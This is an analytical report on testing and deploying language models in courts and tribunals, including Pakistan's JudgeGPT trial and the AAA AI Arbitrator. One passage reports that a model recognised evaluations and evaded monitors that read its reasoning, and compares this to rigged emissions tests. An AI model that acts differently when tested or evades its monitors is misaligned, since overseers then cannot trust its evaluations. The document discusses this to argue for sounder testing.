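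Some of the persuasion came from legal content. In Suttle and Lillis's tests, an advocate given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments beat the same model without the summary in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. The judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last, so the judges were responding to something that these trained readers did not see. The graduates are an uncertain guide, however, since they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

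Human judges presumably favour good advocates too, and a landlord with a lawyer already has an advantage over a tenant without one. The experiment included no human judges, so it cannot show whether models favour good advocates more. AI might even narrow the gap between the parties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally persuasive, and a tribunal that offered both parties the same drafting assistant would remove much of the difference in skill. Nearly all the judge models date from 2025. Newer models may be harder to sway, since the larger model in a family usually was, but this is a guess.

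### Order and wording

Reversing the order of the two arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Some of these changes are random. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its less common answer 8% of the time when asked the same questions repeatedly without any arguments. Two runs of such a model will disagree in between 8% and 15% of cases, so the order of the arguments may not have caused the changes in 11% of Gemini's trials. Randomness does not explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its less common answer only 3% of the time but changed its decision in 18% of trials when the arguments were swapped.

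The wording of a question can matter as much as its order. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on the "ordinary meaning" of legal language, using yes-or-no questions in varying forms. Some models gave the same answer to most questions, whatever the scenario. Such a model would look perfectly consistent in a test that only repeated the question.

A change of model can also reverse an answer. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeal judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and published the exchanges with his opinion. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman repeated his queries about a year later. Google had replaced one of his chatbots, Bard, with Gemini three months before the opinion appeared, and Gemini reversed Bard's answer. Nielsen and colleagues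 partly blame the chat window, which shows one answer and hides how much others would have varied. They recommend software that sends many versions of a question to several models and saves every reply.

Newsom himself worried that lawyers and judges might choose prompts to get the answer they want. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) compares this to choosing a convenient dictionary and suggests asking several models as a check. This helps against one model's quirks, but a determined user can still search for a wording that gets that answer from all of them.

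### Stated reasons and actual reasons

If a draft depended on the order of the arguments, that order would not appear among its stated reasons. Suttle and Lillis also found that a judge model occasionally reasoned towards one party and then named the other as the winner. This suggests that the reasons a model writes may not be the ones behind its decision, as was true of the human judges in the war-crimes experiment.

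To check directly whether a model's stated reasons match its actual ones, a researcher would need to see how it reached its answer. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, could not do this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They gave it the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to write an assessment and predict the ruling. Before answering, the model generated on average between 1,700 and 3,550 tokens (fragments of words) of internal reasoning, which OpenAI does not disclose. OpenAI sometimes provides a short summary of this reasoning, but with the simplest prompt the summary was empty half the time. Raina and colleagues found no mismatch between stated and actual reasons, but they could not have detected one without access to the reasoning.

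To test whether better written reasons went with better predictions, three senior law students marked the model's assessments of 22 cases against the court's own judgments. A prompt that set out the court's four-step test raised the average mark for thoroughness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, a difference of one case. Always answering "violation" would also have scored 77%. Across all the marked assessments, thoroughness barely correlated with correct predictions (0.08). The sample is small, and some of the judgments may have been in the model's training data, which would inflate its accuracy.

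One case that illustrates the marks concerned a Turkish prison that had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that this was unlawful. That finding would have decided the case, but the model went on to the later steps of the test anyway. The court had accepted that the restriction had a legal basis, which the parties did not dispute. It found the restriction proportionate because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages, a point the model missed.

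### Machines that mark machines

Marking legal reasoning by hand is slow, so developers often have another model do it. Raina and colleagues gave the students' marking scheme to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On thoroughness, the three models agreed with one another more than the students did (0.41 against 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But each model's marks correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI graders are consistent but not valid.

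The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and their agreement coefficient is low partly because they gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5. If their agreement really is as low as 0.09, their average is so noisy that even a perfect grader would correlate with it at only about 0.5, which is not so far from GPT-5.5's 0.33.

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for membership sit an official examination, in which they take a knowledge test and then write a judgment in an invented case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on this examination under the same time limits, but with access to statutes and past rulings that human candidates did not have. The official examiners and GPT-4o both marked the judgments, with a pass mark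 of 50. GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model | Examiners' mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a small Polish model) | 8 | 85 |

The examiners and GPT-4o disagreed most over the use of legal provisions, worth 30 marks. The examiners gave every model 0 because they found misapplied and nonexistent articles, while GPT-4o gave every model 28. The examiners also admitted that the judgments had looked correct at first glance. One of their comments was that GPT-4.1's paper had "invented a problem not present in the case".

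This was one case, with one attempt per model, and both the candidates and the grader are now old. Newer models would very likely score higher, and the law students' marks for GPT-5.4 support this, although they were for a different task. A newer grader might also be stricter, but a court would have to check this by comparing the grader with human examiners, as the Polish study did. The office that supports the chamber started the study to help decide how far to use such models, and it learned of the problem before any party to a real dispute was affected.

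### When the right authority is missing

Most legal tests include the correct answer among the choices, as did the car-accident experiment in which GPT-5 scored 100%. In practice, a tribunal may have no precedent on scratched floors, and a drafting system should then report that there is none.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models do this. The test uses passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case, with the description of what that case decided (its holding) removed. The model chooses the missing holding from five candidates. In 1,670 of 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, and added the option "none of these" throughout. The six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the passages where none was right:

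| Model | Picked a holding when none was right |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 62% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% |

Newer models do better than GPT-4o-mini, though Claude Haiku 5.5 is only barely better. These are their makers' cheaper models, and Demir ran them with as little reasoning as they allow, so the strongest models might be more careful. Demir partly blames the way developers score models. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

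Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered passages, but it also rejected the right holding in 26% of the unaltered ones. Combining two models worked better. Gemini alone gave a wrong citation in 18.4% of all passages and needlessly sent 3.0% to a person for checking. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell by 9.0 points to 9.4%, and needless checks rose by 9.7 points to 12.7%. The combination is therefore preferable if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless check, and for a tribunal it is surely far worse than that.

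A model that writes freely can also invent an authority. Demir cites an evaluation of commercial legal research tools, some sold as "hallucination-free", in which 17% to 33% of the answers were false or unsupported. An earlier study found a rate of 58% or higher for general-purpose models. A 2026 comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models found no steady improvement, and GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. By October 2026 a public database listed 2,203 court matters involving such errors, including some in judges' orders. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support, an error that a clerk will miss by checking only that the case exists.

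### Uneven performance across court tasks

A system can be good at one part of a judge's work and poor at another. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test, covers summarising judgments, finding relevant precedents, identifying the legal issues and analysing evidence. Each of its 1,414 true-or-false items targets one of eight risks, and three attorneys checked the answers. The test uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, and guessing would score roughly 0.5 on a balanced set of questions.

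Because the 13 models include both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the results show what improved between them:

| Risk | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting invented content | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Changing its answer when the prompt changes | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Yielding to a leading instruction | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Misapplying a statute | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Missing an omission | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Scores for detecting omissions barely improved, and GPT-5.4 did little better than guessing. The 13 models scored lowest, averaging 0.29, when they had to notice that a list of precedents left out an important one. However, the test allowed only very short answers, which left no room for written reasoning, and the omission score comes from just 36 source items.

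Omissions are hard to notice from a summary alone, because everything in it may be true. In one item, Korea's Supreme Court had held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. The model Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that stated this result correctly but left out the evidence for it and the court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view.

The Polish study found similarly uneven performance. On 101 real cases, GPT-4.1 extracted formal details such as dates, fees and whether the right people had received notice with about 98% accuracy, but it failed the written judgment. For the housing tribunal, this favours using a model to check the 30-day deadline but not to decide the dispute over the scratched floor.

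### Why a good test result may not carry over

Suttle and Lillis told their advocates to be honest and faithful to the facts, and gave the judge one neutral summary. Real parties dispute the facts, leave things out and sometimes cite cases that do not exist. In the persuadability experiment, Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the side that made fewer arguments, while the Qwen models favoured the side that made more. Anyone with access to the tribunal's model can look for such preferences by testing a submission on it a thousand times, which a lawyer can't do with a human judge.

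Suppose that each rewording of a submission has an independent 11% chance of reversing the result in a close case. A lawyer who tries ten new versions on the model beforehand would find a winning one in about 69% (1 − 0.89¹⁰) of the close cases that the first version would have lost. Real versions would not be independent, and a reversal caused by randomness might not recur when the tribunal runs the model. Still, a test with one ordinary submission per case would miss the problem.

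The model may also behave differently under test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations, according to OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Tidy, anonymous cases with a fixed answer format are easy to recognise as tests. These findings do not show that the model would decide a deposit dispute differently if it recognised one, but if it did, the test would have the same flaw as the laboratory tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars.

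### What an adequate test would contain

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey existing tests in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* and argue that an evaluation has to cover the result, the reasoning and the constraints on the system, such as fairness and resistance to manipulation. They find that most tests cover a single task, and that tests of reasoning are hard to extend because they depend on marking schemes that experts write by hand.

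In the housing tribunal's test, the random sample of closed files should include some that lack the evidence or authority needed to decide them. The tribunal should report separately how often the system decides these incomplete files and how often it refuses to decide complete ones, because a single accuracy figure would not distinguish the two errors.

Testers should then run each file through the system several times unchanged, to measure randomness, and several times with legally irrelevant changes, such as reversing the order of the arguments, putting the same points in plainer English, or adding a leading question from the tribunal member. They should also rewrite the weaker side's case with the best model available. After that, the tribunal should pay experienced lawyers to try to make the system reach the wrong result by any means a real party might use.

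Legal experts should grade the reasons as well as the results, without knowing which decisions a machine wrote. An AI grader could take over some of the grading once its grades match the experts' on a sample. Tribunal members should decide some of the same files, with their usual time and support, because nobody can judge whether an 11% reversal rate is high without knowing the members' own rate.

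To make the test harder to recognise, the files should reach the model in the same format and through the same software as live cases. After launch, experts should keep re-examining a random sample of real decisions. Before it sees any results, the tribunal should publish the error rates it will accept, and it should repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

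## JudgeGPT: a randomised trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

Tests before launch cannot show how judges will use a model in their daily work. The best evidence comes from Pakistan, where three researchers and the country's judiciary built a chatbot, JudgeGPT, and offered it to trial judges in a randomised trial. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report in *Courts of Tomorrow* that districts with more trained users resolved more cases and that appeals did not rise. It is harder to tell whether the decisions were as good as before.

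### Why the courts wanted it

Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, about 82% of them in its trial courts. It has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. The judges in the randomised trial each decided about 115 cases a month and had little help with research or drafting.

The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI integration in Pakistan's criminal justice system* (2026) notes that lower courts had already used ChatGPT and similar tools informally for legal research, including in a juvenile bail matter. These tools often invented Pakistani case law, according to *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University. In many courtrooms, the realistic alternative to JudgeGPT was therefore a judge using ChatGPT without training.

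### How JudgeGPT answers a question

JudgeGPT searches a library of 128,292 Pakistani judicial opinions and 943 statutes before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers split these documents into passages of about 1,000 tokens. When a judge asks a question, the software turns it into search terms, finds the ten passages that match best, and adds them to the question. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family then writes the answer, with footnotes that link to the passages. The model's standing instructions, which judges cannot see or edit, tell it to "make sure to only cite cases given to you".

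The footnotes make checking quick, but the judge still has to read the cited passage to see whether it supports the answer. The search matches keywords, so it can miss a relevant ruling that uses different words. As Telkom University points out, the researchers have not reported how often JudgeGPT invents or misstates authorities. They have the chat logs, so they could count these errors.

### Three groups of judges

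The 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judiciary, all volunteered. They ended up in three groups:

- 1,197 received JudgeGPT and targeted training, which consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures and assignments on using the tool for research, summarising and drafting, and on checking its sources.
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a generic course on technology and law.
- 182 received only the generic course.

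In principle, comparing the last two groups shows the effect of access, and comparing the first two shows the effect of targeted training. *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the trial's entry in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry, shows that the actual draw was more complicated and took place in two stages. In February 2024, the researchers randomly split the first 979 volunteers into a group that would start at once and a group that would start in September. All 979 eventually got targeted training. Another 580 judges then signed up, and in October the researchers divided them among the three groups.

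Both of the smaller groups therefore consist entirely of late volunteers, while most of the large group signed up early. The late volunteers differed somewhat from the early ones. For example, they rated their confidence in legal research at about 6.2 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the early volunteers. The cleanest comparison leaves out the early volunteers, which keeps 218 of the judges who got targeted training. In the full sample, targeted training raised the share of judges who said they used generative AI at least weekly by 13 percentage points. Without the early volunteers, the increase was 8 points and could be due to chance.

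About 31% of the judges did not answer the follow-up survey. Mehmood and colleagues calculated that if these judges differed systematically from the rest, the 13-point figure could be as low as 2 points or as high as 32. In the survey, 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT reported using generative AI at least weekly, so the trial compares JudgeGPT with whatever those judges were using, not with unaided human work.

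### What training changed

Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each, while those with generic training had sent fewer than 50. Early volunteers may have been keener, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. The number of judges logging in each month still fell, from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, about 15% of all accounts.

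Training also changed what judges asked for. The lecturers had warned that open-ended legal questions, such as "what is the law on bail?", are especially likely to produce invented answers and are slow to verify. Judges with targeted training asked relatively fewer of these questions and more often had JudgeGPT improve or summarise a text they supplied. Open-ended questions were still the most common use, at about 40% of the average judge's conversations.

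Mehmood and colleagues had a language model sort the chats by how much of their work the judges handed over. Nearly 60% of prompts were requests for information. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the substance and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked "what should be the fate of case?"

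This last fifth, the requests to decide or reason for the judge, matters most for trust because the judiciary had presented JudgeGPT as an assistant that left decisions to judges. According to Telkom University, training lowered the proportion of these requests. But trained judges sent about four times as many prompts, so the number of these requests still rose unless their proportion fell by at least three-quarters. The logs can't show how many of the answers reached a judgment unchanged. A judge might have used an answer as a second opinion or adopted it through automation bias.

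### What changed in the courts

The table gives the main estimates, with 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors. The first two rows compare a district where a fifth of the judges had targeted training, which is the median share, with a district where none had. The other rows compare judges who used JudgeGPT after targeted training with judges who had no access.

| Outcome | Estimated change | 95% interval |
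|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved per district per year | +1,848 (6.3%) | +1,612 to +2,083 |
| Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases | −0.17 | −0.36 to +0.02 |
| How often a grader prefers the judge's later judgments to earlier ones | +17 points | 0 to +34 points |
| Gender bias in the text (0–3 scale) | +0.01 | −0.14 to +0.16 |
| Pro-Muslim bias in the text (0–3 scale) | −0.03 | −0.20 to +0.14 |

David Autor, an MIT economist who was not involved in the trial, told IEEE Spectrum that the 6.3% gain was credible though not overwhelming. JudgeGPT cost about $6 a month per active user to run, while a Pakistani judge earns around $12,300 a year.

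### From districts to judges

Pakistan's Law and Justice Commission publishes the number of cases resolved in each district, but not by each judge, so Mehmood and colleagues could not compare the output of judges with and without JudgeGPT. They tested whether the number of resolved cases changed more between 2021–2023 and 2024 in districts where a larger share of judges had received targeted training in March 2024. In their model, raising that share from zero to one would add an estimated 9,239 resolved cases a year, so a share of 0.20 would add 1,848.

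This shows that something changed in districts with more trained judges, but not that those judges resolved the extra cases. The comparison is also only partly randomised, because a computer decided which volunteers started in March, but the number of volunteers in each district depended on how many judges chose to sign up. If districts with many volunteers were already modernising, their output might have risen anyway. A stronger analysis would compare districts with the same proportion of volunteers and rely only on the random assignment to March or September.

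The year was also unusual because Pakistan's courts resolved 50% more cases in 2024 than in 2023. The researchers measured the effect in numbers of cases, not percentages. A uniform 50% rise adds far more cases in a busy district than in a quiet one, so the estimate would be too high if busy districts had more trained judges. The second group of judges also got JudgeGPT in September 2024, and their work counts towards that year's totals although the calculated share excludes them.

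Mehmood and colleagues answer several of these objections. Before the trial, a district's share of trained judges was not detectably related to its caseload or number of judges. In an analysis by year, there were only small differences before 2024. The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out each region in turn, and it was far larger than most estimates from reshuffling the treatment 1,000 times. Trained judges also did not report longer hours. However, when the researchers replaced the share of trained judges with the logarithm of their number, the effect was only marginally significant.

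Another reason for caution about the size of the effect is that the paper's summary statistics list a maximum "share" of 48, though a share cannot exceed one. This may be a labelling mistake, but if such values entered the main calculation, a few districts could have driven the result.

Second, the estimate implies an improbably large gain per judge. Divided among the 20 judges in an average district, 9,239 extra cases a year comes to about 38 more a month for each trained judge, a 33% increase. But from March to August 2024, judges sent only about 27 prompts a month per account, some of them for homework, so each prompt would have had to lead to more than one extra resolved case on average. That could have happened if judges reused one drafted order in many cases or applied what they had learned to other chatbots, but it seems at least as likely that the true effect is smaller than estimated.

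### Why appeals are a weak measure of quality

Courts like to use appeals as a measure of quality because they already count them. If rushed decisions contained more mistakes, more losing parties should appeal. In the trial, appeals instead fell by less than 1%, a change that was not clearly distinguishable from zero.

A losing party will appeal a wrong decision only if they notice the mistake, think another judge will agree, and have the money and patience to continue. Only about 19 in every 1,000 resolved cases led to an appeal, so appeals don't directly show whether the other 981 were decided correctly. JudgeGPT could also make mistakes harder to notice, since a fluent judgment with footnotes may persuade someone that a bad decision is sound.

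Suppose, with invented error rates, that 100 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong, and that losing parties appeal against 10% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the right ones. Then the tool raises the number of wrong decisions to 120, but better prose cuts the proportion of them that people challenge to 8%:

| Per 1,000 decisions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 120 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 10 | 9.6 |
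| Appeals against right decisions | 9 | 8.8 |
| All appeals | 19 | 18.4 |

Errors could have risen by a fifth while appeals fell by 3%. The trial provides no evidence that this happened, but the appeal figures would not show it if it had.

A change in the mix of cases could also lower the rate. If judges used the time they saved to close abandoned or undisputed cases, few people would appeal those decisions, and the rate would fall even if decisions in contested cases got worse.

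The trial's figures cover only appeals to other judges within the same district court system, not those to the provincial High Courts, and they don't show how many appeals succeeded. Mehmood and colleagues say that meaningful data on reversals may take several years. Reversals would be better evidence because an appeal judge has at least examined the decision, but they would still cover only appealed cases.

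### Writing quality and bias

To measure the quality of judgments, Mehmood and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compare pairs of judgments by the same judge, one from before the trial and one from after, on clarity, the presentation of facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later judgment better about 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% for judges without access. The comparison covered only 259 judges, and a joint test of both groups with access found no statistically significant effect (*p* = 0.19).

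How the researchers obtained the judgments is a bigger problem. Under the original plan in the AEA RCT Registry, Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy would supply a random sample of 50 judgments from before its training and 50 from after. Instead, judges submitted the judgments as part of their courses. A judge who has just learned to polish text with AI may well submit a polished example, which would be weak evidence of how the judge handled the other hundred cases that month.

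The choice of grader could also favour JudgeGPT, because judges who used it submitted judgments containing more AI-written text, and an OpenAI model marked them. To check for this, the researchers asked two experienced Pakistani lawyers to compare 90 of the pairs without knowing which judgment came first. Excluding ties, the lawyers agreed with GPT-5-mini 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time. These results are reasonable evidence that GPT-5-mini can grade writing, and they are better than the AI grader's results in the Polish examination.

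But the lawyers, like GPT-5-mini, assessed only the text of the judgments. They could check whether the reasons fitted the facts as stated, but not whether those facts were right. If a judge overlooked a receipt proving that a tenant had paid, and then wrote a clear judgment ordering her to pay again, neither assessment would have taken the receipt into account.

The bias measure has the same limitation. The trial used GPT-5-mini to check for language that was hostile to women or that relied on Islamic authority more than the case required. There was no clear change, though the interval for gender bias includes a rise of about 60% over the average without JudgeGPT. A judge can also treat women unfairly in polite language, and detecting that would require comparing outcomes for men and women in similar cases.

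### Builders as evaluators

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash designed JudgeGPT, chose how to measure success and analysed the results, so the trial is the developers' own test rather than an independent audit. Ash also taught the courses. All three declare no competing financial interests, but they have a professional interest in a tool they spent years building.

That is no reason to dismiss the study, since the case and appeal figures come from a government body and the lawyers worked blind. An outside team might never have obtained such detailed logs. However, a study like this involves many defensible choices, and people who hope for a good result may make the ones that favour it without noticing. The robustness checks show that some of these choices made little difference, but the same team selected the checks.

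Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before seeing the results, limits this freedom. The January 2024 plan listed use of the tool, the quality of judgments and judges' opinions of AI among its primary outcomes. Case resolution, now the headline result, was a secondary outcome, to be studied "if and when it becomes available". In November 2024, according to the AEA RCT Registry's change log, the researchers removed it from their summary of what the trial would evaluate. The paper explains that the court data became available later, which is plausible, and reprints the original plan with a list of departures from it.

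### The institution behind the tool

The Federal Judicial Academy deployed JudgeGPT, and in several ways it and the researchers behaved as a trustworthy deployer should. Ethics boards in Zurich and Karachi approved the trial, and the judges gave informed consent. The researchers published the model's standing instructions, so outsiders know what it was told to do. They also logged its use and disclosed that a fifth of prompts delegated substantial work, an unflattering finding that a deployer interested only in good publicity would have left out.

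Litigants had a smaller part in these arrangements. The paper's ethics appendix recognises that worse or more biased decisions could harm them, but it describes no procedure for telling them that a judge had used JudgeGPT. A litigant who does not know that the judge used it cannot ask to see the prompts or argue that the judge relied on a bad answer.

Outside oversight was also partly connected to the project. In a Supreme Court judgment, Justice Mansoor Ali Shah called AI a "promising path to operational reform", according to Dawn's *AI platforms such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek can enhance judicial efficiency*. He also wrote that AI must not replace human judges and asked for national guidelines, according to the Daily Times. Mehmood and colleagues thank Shah for guidance and support in developing JudgeGPT. His involvement probably helped the project reach so many courts, but it makes him a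 less independent check on it.

Ash told IEEE Spectrum that the team had also updated the tool's underlying model and database since the period covered by the published results. The new version may well be better, but the trial's results are for the earlier one.

### What a follow-up would have to measure

John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University, told IEEE Spectrum that it was not clear whether the quality of justice had improved. To find out, independent researchers would have to draw decisions at random from court records, including decisions by judges without JudgeGPT. Experts would then review each decision with its full case file, without knowing which judges had used the tool. They should record separately whether the judge got the facts right, cited real and relevant law, and reached a legally acceptable result.

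Mehmood told IEEE Spectrum that expert review of large numbers of judgments was infeasible. The number needed depends on how small a change the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in the error rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many decisions:

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 decisions per group, while a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800. Disagreement between experts and similarities among decisions by the same judge would raise both numbers. The smaller study would be expensive but realistic for a national judiciary, while the larger one would probably be unrealistic.

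Other measurements would cost much less. The researchers could check the citations in a sample of JudgeGPT's answers, and compare its drafts with the signed judgments to see what judges changed. With case records for individual judges, they could compare the 487 who started in March 2024 with the 492 who waited until September. A computer assigned judges to those two groups at random, so this comparison would avoid most of the problems with the district figures. The records should also show how each case ended, because a judge could close 38 more cases a month by dismissing them when a party misses a hearing rather than by hearing the evidence.

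## The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a non-profit organisation that has administered more than eight million disputes since 1926. It uses its AI Arbitrator only if both sides agree, whereas litigants in Pakistan had no say in whether their judge used JudgeGPT. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute have a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. The decision, called an award, is normally final, and courts will enforce it.

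The AI Arbitrator has been available since 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first tool a major arbitration institution had deployed to generate awards.

### From claim to award

Suppose a plastering firm says a building contractor owes it $40,000, and the contractor replies that the plaster is cracking. The firm files its claim on the American Arbitration Association's online platform and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the contractor has ten business days to accept the process. If it refuses, the firm gets the $2,500 back, and the case goes to the association's ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for that.

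If the contractor accepts, each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and the firm can reply. The system summarises these submissions and the parties check the summaries. The system also picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster, using criteria that are not in the rules. Either party can object to the arbitrator, for example on grounds of bias, and the association then appoints a replacement.

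The system next produces a summary of the case, with a timeline and a list of issues, and both parties comment on it. The arbitrator reads the summary and comments and settles the structure of the legal analysis, as National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes. The system then analyses each issue, such as whether the plaster was defective and what repairs would cost, and drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. After that, the parties can ask only for clerical, typographical or calculation errors to be corrected.

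According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties see some of the system's work but not all of it:

| The system's output | Parties | Human arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of each side's submissions | See and correct | Sees |
| Summary of the whole case | See and comment | Sees |
| Analysis of each issue | Do not see | Sees and comments |
| Draft award | Do not see | Sees and can rewrite |

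The parties' check is useful because it covers a weakness in the models. In the Korean tests, models were worst at noticing that something was missing, but a plasterer reading a summary of his own case will quickly notice if it leaves out the contractor's email approving the work. His check ends before the legal judgement begins, though, so if the analysis gives that email too little weight, only the arbitrator has a chance to correct it.

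### Cost, time and expansion

The association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and time savings of 20–25%. Three weeks before the launch, its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed similar figures to "early testing". The figures cannot have come from completed cases, because the AI Arbitrator had issued no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

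Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association also says a case could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75. That would be a cut of 40–50%, about twice the advertised saving. The rules allow more time than that. If both parties use all their time, the contractor's response, the two submissions and the reply take 40 business days, or eight weeks. The parties then comment on the case summary, and the award is due up to five business days later. A case can therefore finish in 30 days only if the parties file well before their deadlines.

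A fixed fee also limits how much checking anyone pays for. Suppose the arbitrator receives $1,500 of the $2,500 fee and normally charges $400 an hour (the $1,500 and $400 are invented). The arbitrator's share would cover less than four hours of work on the file, the summaries, the comments, the analysis and the draft. A commentary on Mondaq asks how arbitrators can check the system's output and still save time. Another Mondaq commentary, *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, points out that the association had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft.

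The association promised to extend the service to other kinds of dispute during 2026. In November, Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) still described it as limited to two-party, documents-only construction cases. The Canadian provider ADR Chambers (2026) launched a similar service for small claims, in which a human arbitrator reviews the AI's award before its release.

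The main addition was the Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced in March. It gives one party a non-binding simulated decision, using the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator, and covers general commercial disputes as well as construction. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) recommends it for trial runs of a party's submissions. A lawyer could also use it to keep rewording an argument until it wins in the simulation. The advantage may be modest, because the simulator receives only one side's submissions and the other side can use it too.

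### What the public knows about accuracy

The association trained the AI Arbitrator on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Outsiders can't tell from this how often the system is right. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, the lawyer Omer Er warns that past awards contain past biases and that a system trained on them may give too little weight to novel arguments. An award also records only the evidence that its author thought worth mentioning, so if an arbitrator in 2015 overlooked an invoice, the award probably doesn't mention it.

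In its launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the association said that starting with a narrow type of case had allowed it to test and validate the system's accuracy, but the statement included no results. The service's page lists percentages for cost and time, industry prizes and the phrase "100% Human Judgment". It doesn't include an error rate, the number of cases or how often arbitrators change the draft.

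*Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey the association published with the legal research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly used AI reported more trust in it than those who did not. People who already trust AI are more likely to use it, so the title may have cause and effect the wrong way round. The survey also measures only how much people trust AI, and people can trust someone who doesn't deserve it, as Zholia Alemi's patients did.

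The association could produce better evidence, because it has closed case files as well as awards. It could use them to compare the system with human arbitrators in a blind test, like the one the housing tribunal needs. Publishing how often arbitrators change the system's drafts would be easier, but the result would be harder to interpret, since a low rate could mean either that the drafts are good or that the arbitrators are hurried.

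### The institution's word

The AAA built the AI Arbitrator, runs it, vouches for it and earns fees from it. The AAA has no obvious reason to favor plasterers over contractors, but it benefits from attracting cases, which gives it a reason to publish flattering results and keep quiet about poor ones. JudgeGPT's developers had a similar interest, but they also published unflattering findings.

The rules give outsiders few ways to check the system. Only the association can interpret the rules. Its staff may "review or direct the AI as needed" during a case, and no rule requires them to tell the parties. This power is probably meant for technical faults, but a party would not know if someone used it for anything else. Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (unconnected with the Pakistani chatbot) reports that the system runs on OpenAI's models. A new model could therefore change the system's drafts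 without any change in the rules.

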